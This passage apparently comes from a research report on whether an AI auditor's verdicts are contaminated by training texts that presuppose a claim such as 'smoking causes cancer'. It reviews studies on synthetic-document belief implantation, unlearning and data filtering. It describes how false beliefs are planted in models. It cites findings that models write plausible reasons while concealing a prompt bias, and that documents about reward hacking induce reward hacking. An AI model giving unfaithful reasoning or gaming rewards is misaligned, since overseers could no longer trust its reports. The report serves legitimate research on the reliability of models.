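Most of these experiments forbade written reasoning, but people who commission an audit would normally want the auditor to write out its reasoning. It might first recall that insurers charge smokers more, that hospitals ask lung patients about smoking and that governments tax cigarettes. Writing these facts down puts them in its context, and the models that Detkov and colleagues tested combined facts far more reliably from context than from memory. The auditor could then reach a conclusion it had not drawn during training. Tests without written reasoning can therefore underestimate how much an auditor will infer.

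The auditor can only connect facts in written reasoning if it can recall them. It may have learned that insurers charge smokers more from reading it in thousands of places, but it is unlikely to remember a single remark about yellow fingers in a novel. Written reasoning therefore adds to the danger mainly when hints are common but training did not connect them.

Forbidding written reasoning would reduce this leakage but make the auditor worse at judging the evidence. If Redwood is right that most progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning, the loss could be large. Suppose an auditor without written reasoning inherits an endorsement 25% of the time and otherwise judges correctly 60% of the time, and that with written reasoning these figures rise to 50% and 80%. By the formula from the previous section, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 without written reasoning and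 1.5 with it. In this made-up case, the commissioners should let the auditor reason in writing, even though that doubles how often it inherits the endorsement.

The commissioners can also inspect the auditor's written steps. If the auditor writes that smoking must be dangerous because insurers charge smokers double, they can see that it relied on a downstream text. But they can't rule out such reliance just because the auditor discusses only the hospital figures. Terry cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who used the examples in a prompt to bias models towards wrong answers. The models wrote plausible reasons for those answers and didn't mention the bias.

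## Learning a claim from documents that take it for granted

Safety researchers use synthetic document finetuning to give models false beliefs, by training them on documents set in a world where a chosen claim is true. For example, they might convince a model that nobody is testing it and then watch what it does.

### How researchers implant a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in this way, usually one per model. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They took three steps for each claim.

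1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It included background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A model listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It then thought up specific documents of each kind, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
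3. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned a finished chat model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the mixture in the same way as in pretraining.

These documents resemble downstream texts, but they also state the claim outright. A commercial kitchen manual might rely on 450°F without comment, while a textbook from the same world would teach it. The model therefore encounters the claim both asserted and assumed, so the results are an upper estimate of the effect the same quantity of downstream texts could have.

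### Which claims took hold

Researchers in this field say that a model believes a claim when it behaves as if the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues tested for such belief in three ways.

- *Generality*: They gave the model tasks to which the claim was only indirectly relevant. The cake model had to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.
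- *Robustness*: They told the model that it had been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that relied on the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.
- *Internal representation*: They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. Then they applied it to the implanted claim.

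The results depended on how plausible the claim was initially. The last column describes a stricter probe, which the researchers trained on a smaller model with 20 false claims and 20 true ones implanted together.

| Kind of claim | Example | Did the model act on the claim and defend it? | Could the stricter probe identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Yes | No, for all of the claims |
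| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | No, for three of the five claims |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliably | Yes |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose surprising real events. The model already treated the false versions, in which those events didn't happen, as likely before any training. The last column is also uncertain, because the probe may have picked up on the style of the documents, which used words of surprise unusually often.

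For an auditor, the smoking claim would probably be near the top of the table. It resembles what the auditor would have learned about asbestos, and little in the training data would contradict it apart from the cigarette companies' denials. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to the false answer before finetuning was a good predictor of whether finetuning would implant the claim (r² was near 0.6 on most tests).

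This is a problem for audits because most widely accepted mistakes are plausible. An auditor might reject the assumption, in some documents, that 2 + 2 varies from place to place, and still adopt a plausible but false belief about diet from documents that take it for granted.

Asking a model to reason longer may not help it reject a false claim it has learned. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, and told it to question the reliability of its own knowledge. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The model changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and on the more plausible claims those changes were usually from the truth to the falsehood. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself. Current models can reason usefully for much longer, so this result may not hold for them. But larger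 models generally believed the implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

The model may also absorb reasons along with the claim. One implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence, which the documents attributed to a fictitious Dr. Elena Marconi. When the researchers asked the finetuned model to improve a trading program, it included the theory in its plan and cited Marconi's 2018 research. An auditor that learned a verdict on smoking from its training texts could similarly support it with arguments from those texts.

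The model would probably not be able to identify the source of the verdict. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) compared models that had learned a false fact from training documents with an unmodified model that had it in the prompt. When the unmodified model went along with the fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source, while the finetuned models presented the fact as their own knowledge. A leak through a document in the prompt is therefore easier to notice than a leak through training.

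*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a model finetuned in this way may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-play. When they instructed a model to pretend a claim was true, it did so on simple questions but did badly once they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The finetuned models did much better. The concern about context has stronger support. The model trained on the inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a passage about it. People who commission an audit would get the same unearned endorsement from role-play as from belief, but if the belief depends on context, two ways of asking about smoking could get different verdicts.

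### What made the documents persuasive

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to find out which features mattered. These results are the most relevant to leakage, because downstream texts have only some of those features.

The researchers started with poor documents, which mentioned the claim only vaguely, contradicted the description of the invented world in places, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as "[Name Here]". They then had a model improve one feature of the documents at a time. Supporting the claim more clearly and directly substantially strengthened the trained model's belief in it, as did making the documents more consistent with the invented world. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

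The result on directness suggests that a thousand downstream texts would leak the smoking claim less than a thousand plain statements would, because most of them support it only vaguely. This helps withholding, but the result on consistency is a problem for it, at least on settled questions. Once nearly everyone accepts a claim, tax debates, questionnaires and novels are all consistent with it and with one another, without anyone coordinating them. Texts about a disputed claim conflict, so they should leak less.

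The variety of the documents mattered too. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they were much less likely to apply the claim to related problems, such as the bakery's maintenance budget.

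Downstream texts about smoking are naturally varied. If the same pattern holds for them, the leak would affect the auditor's answer to "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" and could also affect how it interprets the hospital figures. For instance, it might be quicker to dismiss air pollution as an alternative explanation. The auditor would appear to be weighing the evidence while already leaning towards one reading of it.

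The researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and further documents increased belief most for the least plausible claims. For the more plausible claims, training repeatedly on a much smaller set worked about as well as a single pass through all 40,000. But for one egregious claim, that programmers commonly use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the model was trained repeatedly on only 2,000 different documents. A standard sentence that thousands of websites copy from an insurer could therefore leak a plausible conclusion more effectively than its lack of variety suggests.

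A leak can also cross languages. Slocum and colleagues trained models only on English documents, yet the models' answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean agreed with the implanted claims as often as their answers in English did. An engineer who filtered only the English part of a corpus would have to expect Korean texts about smoking to shape the auditor's answers in English.

### Who wrote the document

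Slocum and colleagues tested whether a source's authority affects how well training implants a claim, just as a person would give more weight to a doctor's passing remark about smoking than to a stranger's. They rewrote the finished documents to attribute everything to well-known people and institutions, to attribute it to believable fictional ones, or to remove all names and signs of authority. These three versions implanted the claims equally well. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, particularly one in which the model had to compare two technical descriptions. But this change also made the documents more generic, so the drop may have little to do with credibility.

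An earlier experiment shows that training can produce something like trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Some training texts defined a string, and each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data ("What did xyz do?" "Queen"), while those with the second tag never did.

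In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but without any questions and answers. The model made more use of the definitions with the reliable tag, even though nothing in the second stage showed which tag was reliable. Its earlier training on the tags had changed how much it learned from new text.

The effect was small and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. In the first stage, the model absorbed even the unreliable definitions to some extent. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly which person a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, and they could not explain why.

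The two studies are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a tag that perfectly predicted whether a definition was right, across hundreds of examples. When the tag was right only half the time, the model stopped distinguishing right definitions from wrong ones. The names of real institutions are a much weaker signal, since both good and bad claims circulate under them. Slocum and colleagues also gave each model only one version of the documents, which all agreed, so no model had to choose between conflicting claims from a famous professor and an anonymous one.

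*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when sources in a prompt conflict, models consistently favour those with a higher reputation, even when they have the option not to answer. The experiment used made-up data in which both alternatives were equally plausible. The contrast with training suggests that a model can recognise a credible source when comparing two, but makes little use of this ability while learning to predict text.

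If so, an engineer can't make a corpus safe by removing only the authoritative downstream texts. A forum post that calls cigarettes "cancer sticks" could leak as much as a remark in a medical journal. The same finding would also weaken the main argument for giving an inherited verdict some credit, that experts' acceptance of a claim is evidence for it. An auditor that learned equally from everyone would endorse popular superstitions as readily as medical consensus.

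### Refutations and fiction

A model can also learn a claim from texts that reject it. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A second version of the notice also listed the specific errors in the document, and a third described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These notices reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others.

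The models could understand the notices. When the researchers showed them the documents and asked whether these were trustworthy, the models easily identified the documents as false. During training, the models either didn't use this ability or absorbed the contents anyway.

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) report that models' belief in a claim rose from 2.5% to 88.6% after training on documents that flagged it as false, and to 92.4% after training on documents without the flags. But when the negation was part of the sentence that stated the claim, the models mostly learned the negation correctly.

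This is probably because of how training works. Once the model can predict the one-sentence notice at the top, it has little more to learn from that notice. The hundreds of tokens that follow are easier to predict if the model has learned the claim. In "Smoking does not cause lung cancer", by contrast, the claim never appears without "not", so a model that predicts the sentence well has learned the denial.

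Cigarette companies produced denials of both kinds. A flat statement that cigarettes do not cause cancer would probably teach the auditor that they don't. But a pamphlet headed "Myths about tobacco" might describe the doctors' findings at length before calling them unproven, and the auditor could learn more from the description than from the heading. A filter that removed only texts endorsing the smoking claim would keep both. Fiction carries a similar risk. If a doctor in a novel explains to a patient what forty cigarettes a day have done to his lungs, the label "novel" may protect the auditor no better than "Makebelievistan" did.

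Real refutations differ somewhat from these documents. A good refutation argues against the claim throughout, with much of the negation inside individual sentences. Real novels also appear in the same corpus as encyclopedias and reviews that identify their contents as invented. The experiments mainly show that a warning label at the top of a text does little to stop a model from learning the claims that follow.

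In one version of the experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations instead of documents, and began each conversation with an instruction to pretend that a false description was true. When they later removed the instruction, the models did not believe the claims, however plausible the claims were. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents only partly prevented belief. The researchers suggest that the models had attached the false claims to a role they had learned to play. Ordinary documents, such as insurance forms that assume smoking is dangerous, rarely mark their assumptions so explicitly.

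### Asserted and presupposed claims

The most useful experiment on leakage would vary only whether the training texts assert a claim or presuppose it. One model would train on sentences like "The drug causes headaches" and another on sentences like "Doctors were slow to realise that the drug causes headaches", with equal numbers of texts and similar vocabulary. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Several published experiments come close, and their results seem at first to disagree.

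In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) compared direct and indirect statements of made-up facts, for example that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lions. The direct texts stated each fact in ten different wordings. The indirect texts used temporary labels. A passage might label three cities red, green and blue, with green for Copperton, and then state that the capital of Andoria is green, so a reader has to combine the two statements to learn the fact. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

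| Question | After direct texts | After indirect texts |
|---|---|---|
| What is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with a choice of answers | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| What is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The models trained on indirect texts used the facts much more flexibly. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained on direct statements can rely on learning only which words go together. In support of this, models trained on the direct texts gave "Copperton" nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". The indirect texts prevented this shortcut because other cities appeared as close to the word "Andoria" as Copperton did.

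Models learned better from indirect texts than from direct ones here, while Slocum and colleagues found that models learned worse from vague documents. The results probably differ because an indirect text can still settle a fact completely, as each passage about the coloured cities does, whereas a vague document leaves it open. How well a model learns a claim seems to depend on how precisely a reader can work it out from the text, and on whether the model has to work it out to predict the text.

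By that standard, some downstream texts about smoking should leak much more than others. "She had never smoked, so her doctors looked for another cause of her lung cancer" makes little sense unless smoking causes lung cancer, while "We adjusted for smoking status" is compatible with almost any view of what smoking does. This is only an extrapolation, because the two lines in the coloured cities case together *entail* the fact, whereas a real presupposition treats it as something the reader already accepts.

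Slocum and colleagues also generated plain informational text that explained claims directly, without pretending to be a news article or a textbook from another world. With the number of tokens held equal, this text implanted the claims less well than the full documents did. Setting a claim in a world that takes it for granted therefore seems to implant it better than explanation alone, but the comparison is inexact because the full documents also explained the claims.

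Krasheninnikov and colleagues briefly tried replacing their random tags with "is" and "is not". The model learned the "is" definitions better when asked who a string stood for, but not when asked about details such as the country where the person had lived. This suggests that even a plain assertion and a plain denial can have similar effects on questions one inference away from the claim. Presupposition is far closer to assertion than denial is, so it would be surprising if presupposed claims leaked nothing.

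A text can also influence an auditor by describing how AI systems behave. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents about whether Claude, a chatbot, engages in *reward hacking*, or getting a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking, but they could make it more or less common, depending on what they described. Hu and colleagues present this as preliminary work. If the result holds up, a newspaper article complaining that "chatbots keep telling smokers to quit" could leak a verdict by teaching the auditor what a chatbot is expected to answer.

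### Concentrated documents and scattered remarks

All of these studies finetuned finished models on concentrated material, while an auditor would encounter downstream texts during pretraining, scattered among other texts. The total amounts may be similar, though. The previous section's 100,000 sentences about smoking come to 2 million tokens, and implanted beliefs began to emerge at 1 to 5 million.

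But about half of the documents in Slocum and colleagues' main mixture were about a single claim. In a corpus of 550 billion tokens, the smoking sentences would be roughly 100,000 times more diluted. On average, 5.5 million tokens about other subjects would separate each one from the next, and training on those tokens could weaken what the model had just learned.

Concentrated training also has side effects that scattered remarks probably lack. When the training data included no ordinary web pages, Slocum and colleagues' models kept bringing up the implanted claim where it didn't belong. A model trained on false claims about a drug for a nerve disease mentioned the drug when a user asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Sutradhar and Roger found that models finetuned on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river, although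 their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning didn't fall. Part of the belief in these experiments may therefore come from a general decline in the ability to tell true from false. But Sutradhar and Roger also found that a finetuned model's internal activity still marked other false facts as false, so this decline can't be the whole explanation.

A little evidence suggests that models still learn a belief when the synthetic documents are diluted with other text. Mixing in an equal amount of web text, and marking the synthetic documents with a prefix that the model didn't have to predict, removed most of the unwanted mentions without much effect on belief. But this diluted the documents only by a factor of two, so it is weak evidence about dilution by a factor of 100,000.

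Other differences make leakage easier in pretraining. Most of the implanted claims had to replace something the model already knew, such as the 350°F baking temperature in many recipes. The filter would have removed most explicit statements about smoking before training began, so the auditor would have much less to unlearn. The corpus would also still contain real evidence for the smoking claim, whereas nothing outside the synthetic documents supported baking cakes at 450°F.

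Researchers could measure the effect of dilution by inventing a harmless fact, adding sentences that presuppose it to a pretraining corpus in different amounts, and training a small model on each version. Training a second set of models on sentences that assert the same fact would also provide the missing comparison between asserted and presupposed claims. Until someone does this, the finetuning studies support the conclusion that texts that consistently rely on a plausible claim can teach it to a model if they carry enough weight in training, regardless of who wrote them and even when a label calls them false. It would be risky to assume that the texts relying on a claim as widely used as the one about smoking carry too little weight.

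## How much must be removed before a conclusion cannot be re-derived

If an auditor can learn from downstream texts that smoking causes lung cancer, an engineer might delete those texts as well, but it isn't obvious how many would have to go. Researchers have studied a similar problem in *unlearning*, which means removing something, such as a person's private details, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. After a fact is removed, the model may retain others that imply it.

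### Forgetting a fact and everything that implies it

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set a stricter goal that they call *deep unlearning*. Let K be the set of facts a model knows and R a set of inference rules. Ω(K, R) is everything that follows from K when someone applies the rules as often as possible, including K itself. If U is the set of facts that the model forgets, it has deeply unlearned a target fact k when

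k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

In words, k must not follow from the facts the model still knows.

The following small family is adapted from one of their examples. The model knows six facts, and T is the target.

- T: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- F: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- H: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- W: Xavier's wife is Camila.
- S: Wyatt's sister is Ruth.
- M: Ruth's mother is Camila.

There are three rules:

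1. A woman's husband's child is her child.
2. If a man's wife is Camila, then Camila's husband is that man (and likewise for any other couple).
3. A person's sister's mother is that person's mother too.

Forgetting T alone achieves nothing, because H and F imply it. Forgetting H as well doesn't help, because W restores it. The model must therefore forget either F or both H and W. S and M together also imply T, by way of Ruth, so the model must forget one of them too. That leaves four options for what to forget along with T: F and S; F and M; H, W and S; or H, W and M.

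| Facts to forget | Facts the model can keep |
|---|---|
| T, F, S | H, W, M |
| T, F, M | H, W, S |
| T, H, W, S | F, M |
| T, H, W, M | F, S |

Each of these sets is *minimal*, meaning that T becomes derivable again if the model keeps any one fact in it. The first two are also the smallest. In a larger invented family of 100 people, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts. Preventing a single fact from being derived could require forgetting more than ten others.

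They score an unlearning method on recall and accuracy. *Recall* is the share of a minimal set that the model has forgotten, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. *Accuracy* is the share of the facts outside that set that the model still knows. Suppose a method makes the model forget T, F and H. Its recall is 2/3 because the model has forgotten two of the three facts in the first set, and its accuracy is 2/3 because the model has needlessly lost one of the three facts outside that set. The model has forgotten as many facts as the best solution requires, but the target can still be derived from S and M.

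### How well the methods work

Wu and colleagues taught four models, with up to 8 billion parameters, the facts about their invented family, then tried four unlearning methods on 55 target facts, one at a time. *Gradient ascent*, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted fact, was the best method for removing only the target, and it did little other damage. But no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy, even though each had to remove only one fact. The best result was for Llama 2 7B, which lost 23% of the other facts by the time recall reached 0.8.

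A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard, since the target can still be derived until recall reaches 1. The damage was worst among facts close to the target. On the two larger models, gradient ascent left over 80% of the facts about people's jobs, birthplaces and birth years intact, but only about 60% of the family relationships.

Those methods were given only the target and had no information about which other facts supported it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, looked for the supporting facts first. They used the *Harry Potter* novels, in which a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it from their having the same parents. For each of 100 targets, they searched the model's own knowledge for chains of facts that supported it. They then made the model forget either every fact in those chains or only a *minimum cut*, the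 cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain. (A fact costs more to remove if the model is more confident of it.)

The table shows results for one method, which makes the unwanted answers less likely while continuing to train on facts the model should keep. A score of 1 means every chain is broken.

| What the model had to forget | Gemma 4 31B: score | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged | Qwen3.5 27B: score | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged |
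|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the targets | 0.39 | 93% | 0.56 | 95% |
| The targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% | 0.95 | 61% |
| The targets and a minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 0.88 | 89% |

Removing everything that supported the targets worked, but it badly damaged Gemma's retention of nearby facts. The minimum cut was a good compromise for Qwen but a mediocre one for Gemma. The score may overstate how well all three approaches work, because it measures whether the model retains the facts in each chain and doesn't directly test whether it can infer the target.

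Forgetting also became less effective as the number of targets grew. The average score for the minimum cut on Qwen, across five methods, fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search may have missed more of the chains for the additional targets, and engineers can't deliberately break chains they don't know about. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, about half the number found by searching a database built from the novels.

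The kind of inference matters too. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six forms of reasoning on three models. After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 72% on direct questions but by only 33% on questions the model could answer by ruling out the alternatives. Another method, which shifts the model's attention away from important words, made the same model 55% more accurate on questions that required applying a general rule to a particular case. A test limited to direct questions or simple chains of inference can therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

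A model could also infer by elimination that smoking causes lung cancer. A report might state that radon, asbestos and air pollution together account for only a small share of lung cancers. Even if it never mentions cigarettes, it implies that something else causes the rest.

### What an auditor has to keep

Deep unlearning would make an auditor useless. An engineer who wanted to make the smoking claim impossible to derive would have to remove the hospital figures and the experiments on mice that support it, which would leave the auditor with no evidence to judge.

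An auditor needs nearly the opposite. As before, let C be the claim that smoking causes lung cancer and A the claim that people accept C. The engineer should keep the evidence for and against C, and remove enough of the rest that the auditor can't infer A from it. If the evidence is strong, the auditor may still infer C and then guess that other people accept it too. This is harmless because the auditor reached C first, so the engineer has to block only the routes to A that don't go through C.

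This is hard because there are so many of those routes. In the example of Camila's family, removing one fact can break a whole chain of inference, but with smoking, every tax, questionnaire and passing remark is a separate short route to the conclusion, so developers would have to remove nearly all of them.

Suppose again that a corpus contains 100,000 sentences that rely on the claim, and that each independently multiplies the odds on A by 1.05. Fourteen of them nearly double the odds (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98). If only one hint in ten affects the model, the engineer could leave about 140 without doubling the odds, but would have to find the other 99.86%. Real sentences often repeat each other, so the true requirement is probably less severe, but removing most of the hints would still fall far short of it.

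### Filters that start from a list of words

O'Brien and colleagues' filter for dangerous biology is a useful comparison because it caught nearly everything it was designed to catch. It first checks documents against a list of key terms. In the milder version, it then sends those containing at least two of the terms to a classifier.

O'Brien and colleagues kept 6,178 terms, such as "phlebovirus" and "viral assembly". A term qualified only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers were in papers on the dangerous subjects. They trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Because their expert-labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, they had a model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would recognise the same knowledge in other kinds of text.

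In a test that included ordinary web documents, the word list caught 98% of the dangerous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the dangerous subjects when each possible answer was scored separately, without showing the model the full list of options. Their general knowledge showed no apparent loss.

A filter that caught 98% of the smoking sentences would leave 2,000 of them, far more than 140. It would probably catch less than 98%, because the claim has no distinctive vocabulary. The word "smoking" also appears in texts about salmon, chimneys and restaurants, so it could easily fail a 40% rule. A nurse's note that reads "Ask about smoking" would contain at most one listed term, and the filter requires two.

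The classifier can't catch such texts, because it reviews only the documents that the word list flags. Going by O'Brien and colleagues' figures, running it on every document would take only about 2.6% as much computing power as the training itself, if unflagged documents are about as long as flagged ones. The bigger obstacle is supplying labelled examples of texts that take the smoking claim for granted, which would have to cover tax debates, novels, jokes and medical forms.

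O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text, which don't depend on precise knowledge. People's acceptance of the smoking claim falls in between. It is a single fact, but its traces are spread across the corpus almost as widely as those of a general tendency. The success of O'Brien and colleagues with biology may therefore be weak evidence of how well an engineer could hide it.

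### Removing neighbouring subjects as well

An engineer who can't identify every trace could remove whole subjects where traces are likely to appear. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) compared narrow and wide removal by training small models on English Wikipedia. One filter removed the articles classified as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The other also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

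The wider filter left the model worse at predicting biology articles, so the model had been learning some biology from the neighbouring subjects. The wider filter also made the missing knowledge slightly harder to restore, since the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 85 million after the narrow filter.

This gain was modest, and the wider filter hurt the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment so much that the narrow filter offered the better balance between forgetting biology and keeping those subjects. Knowledge of culture, history and other subjects far from biology improved slightly with both filters, because the researchers kept the total amount of training the same and so trained the models more on the remaining articles.

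For an auditor of the smoking claim, the neighbouring subjects include medicine, which contains most of the evidence. An engineer could more safely remove distant subjects that contain traces but no evidence, such as song lyrics or debates about taxes. The auditor would then be ignorant of music and public finance, but it doesn't need either to interpret hospital figures.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, suggests how much text such removal could involve. The paper studied what models learn from text about AI, and its filter for discussion of AI flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. If a filter for smoking flagged a similar share of a 550-billion-token corpus, the engineer would lose about 51 billion tokens to remove sentences totaling only 2 million.

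Filtering can also have a smaller effect than O'Brien and colleagues found. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) describes using a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced the model's advantage over guessing on questions about these weapons by about a third and had little effect on its other abilities. That could be a worthwhile safety measure, but an auditor that kept two-thirds of what it would have learned about people's beliefs would not be independent of those beliefs.

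Shilov and colleagues propose training the model on everything and then removing part of the model. During training, texts labelled as biology can change only a small set of parameters reserved for them. Afterwards, the researchers set those parameters to zero. The labelling doesn't have to be perfect, because unlabelled biology texts also tend to change mainly the reserved parameters.

The most precise measurement of this used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The experiment left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Across models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less Spanish leaked through in the larger ones.

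If this worked for the smoking claim, an engineer could label some of the downstream texts and rely on training to direct the others to the same reserved parameters. But Spanish is easy to tell from English, while "95 of the 100 patients smoked" and "her doctors looked for another cause" are about the same subject, so those parameters might absorb the evidence along with the texts that presuppose the claim. The largest model in the study was also tiny by current standards, with 254 million parameters.

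### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents can't keep the hospital figures without also keeping the conclusion the doctors probably drew in the same paper.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. They cite GPT-2 as an early sign that this could matter. Its developers trained it on English documents, some of which contained short French phrases, and it learned basic French from those phrases. A document filter would have had to delete many English pages to remove a few French words.

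Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving their knowledge of biology. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less harm to knowledge of biology. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for filtering a large auditor's training data.

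Token filtering could delete "We conclude that smoking causes lung cancer" from the hospital paper and keep the figures. It could also edit some downstream texts. In "She had never smoked, so her doctors looked for another cause of her lung cancer", changing "another" to "a" removes part of the hint. But "so" still connects her not smoking with the search for a cause, and the filter would have to remove that too. After enough such edits, little of the original sentence would be left.

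Rathi and Radford removed tokens in two ways. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the unwanted words but isn't trained to predict them. This keeps the surrounding text coherent, though Rathi and Radford note that the model may still learn something about the hidden subject from the context. Loss masking would be risky for an auditor, because the auditor would read the conclusion while learning to predict the rest of each paper. The second method replaces the unwanted words with a marker, so the auditor never reads the conclusion but can tell where something was removed.

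Token filtering still requires a way to recognise the traces. Rathi and Radford's classifier was built to detect medical content, most of which is recognisable from its words. An auditor's filter would have to delete medical content that assumes the claim while keeping medical content that bears on it. That distinction often depends on a whole passage, so even a very good token-level classifier might miss it.

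### A test that needs an AI with no talk of consciousness

Some ideas are so much a part of ordinary language that removing every trace of them would leave very little text. This is a problem for a test that the philosopher Susan Schneider developed with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner to find out whether an AI is conscious, meaning that it has experiences.

An AI that has read what people write about their inner lives can produce similar sentences whether or not it has an inner life. To rule out what this report calls an inherited verdict, Schneider proposes keeping the AI from learning about human consciousness before the test. The examiners then ask it whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program, or see whether it can make sense of a mind leaving its body or swapping bodies with another. If it grasps such ideas easily without having learned them from people, Schneider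 takes this as evidence that it is drawing on its own experiences.

In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel (2021) object that the test has an *audience problem*. The people who most need it doubt that a machine built in a certain way could be conscious, however well it behaves. The same doubt gives them a reason to reject the result, since the AI's answers are just more behaviour. Udell and Schwitzgebel do think the test could be useful to people with other views about consciousness. An audit of the smoking claim can meet similar resistance, because even a perfectly filtered corpus won't persuade someone who thinks language models can't weigh evidence at all.

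Vocabulary would be a separate problem even if everyone accepted the test, because the AI needs a fair amount of language to understand the examiners' questions. An engineer could delete philosophy papers on consciousness and books about meditation and ghosts, but everyday sentences like "the soup tastes burnt", "my knee hurts" and "I thought I heard the door" also assume that people have experiences. If the engineer kept such sentences, the AI would have thousands of examples of how people talk about their inner lives. Deleting them all would remove nearly all fiction and conversation, and the AI might no longer understand the questions.

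The claim that smoking causes cancer is much easier to withhold than the belief that people make choices. An engineer can delete phrases that presuppose the smoking claim, such as "cancer stick", and still have a usable corpus of English. A specialised claim, such as which of two enzymes acts first in a cell, would be easier still to withhold. But sentences as ordinary as "she decided to stay" assume that people make choices, so it is hard to see how anyone could withhold that belief. An AI that could read well enough to audit such a claim would almost certainly have learned that people accept it.

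### Clues from missing texts

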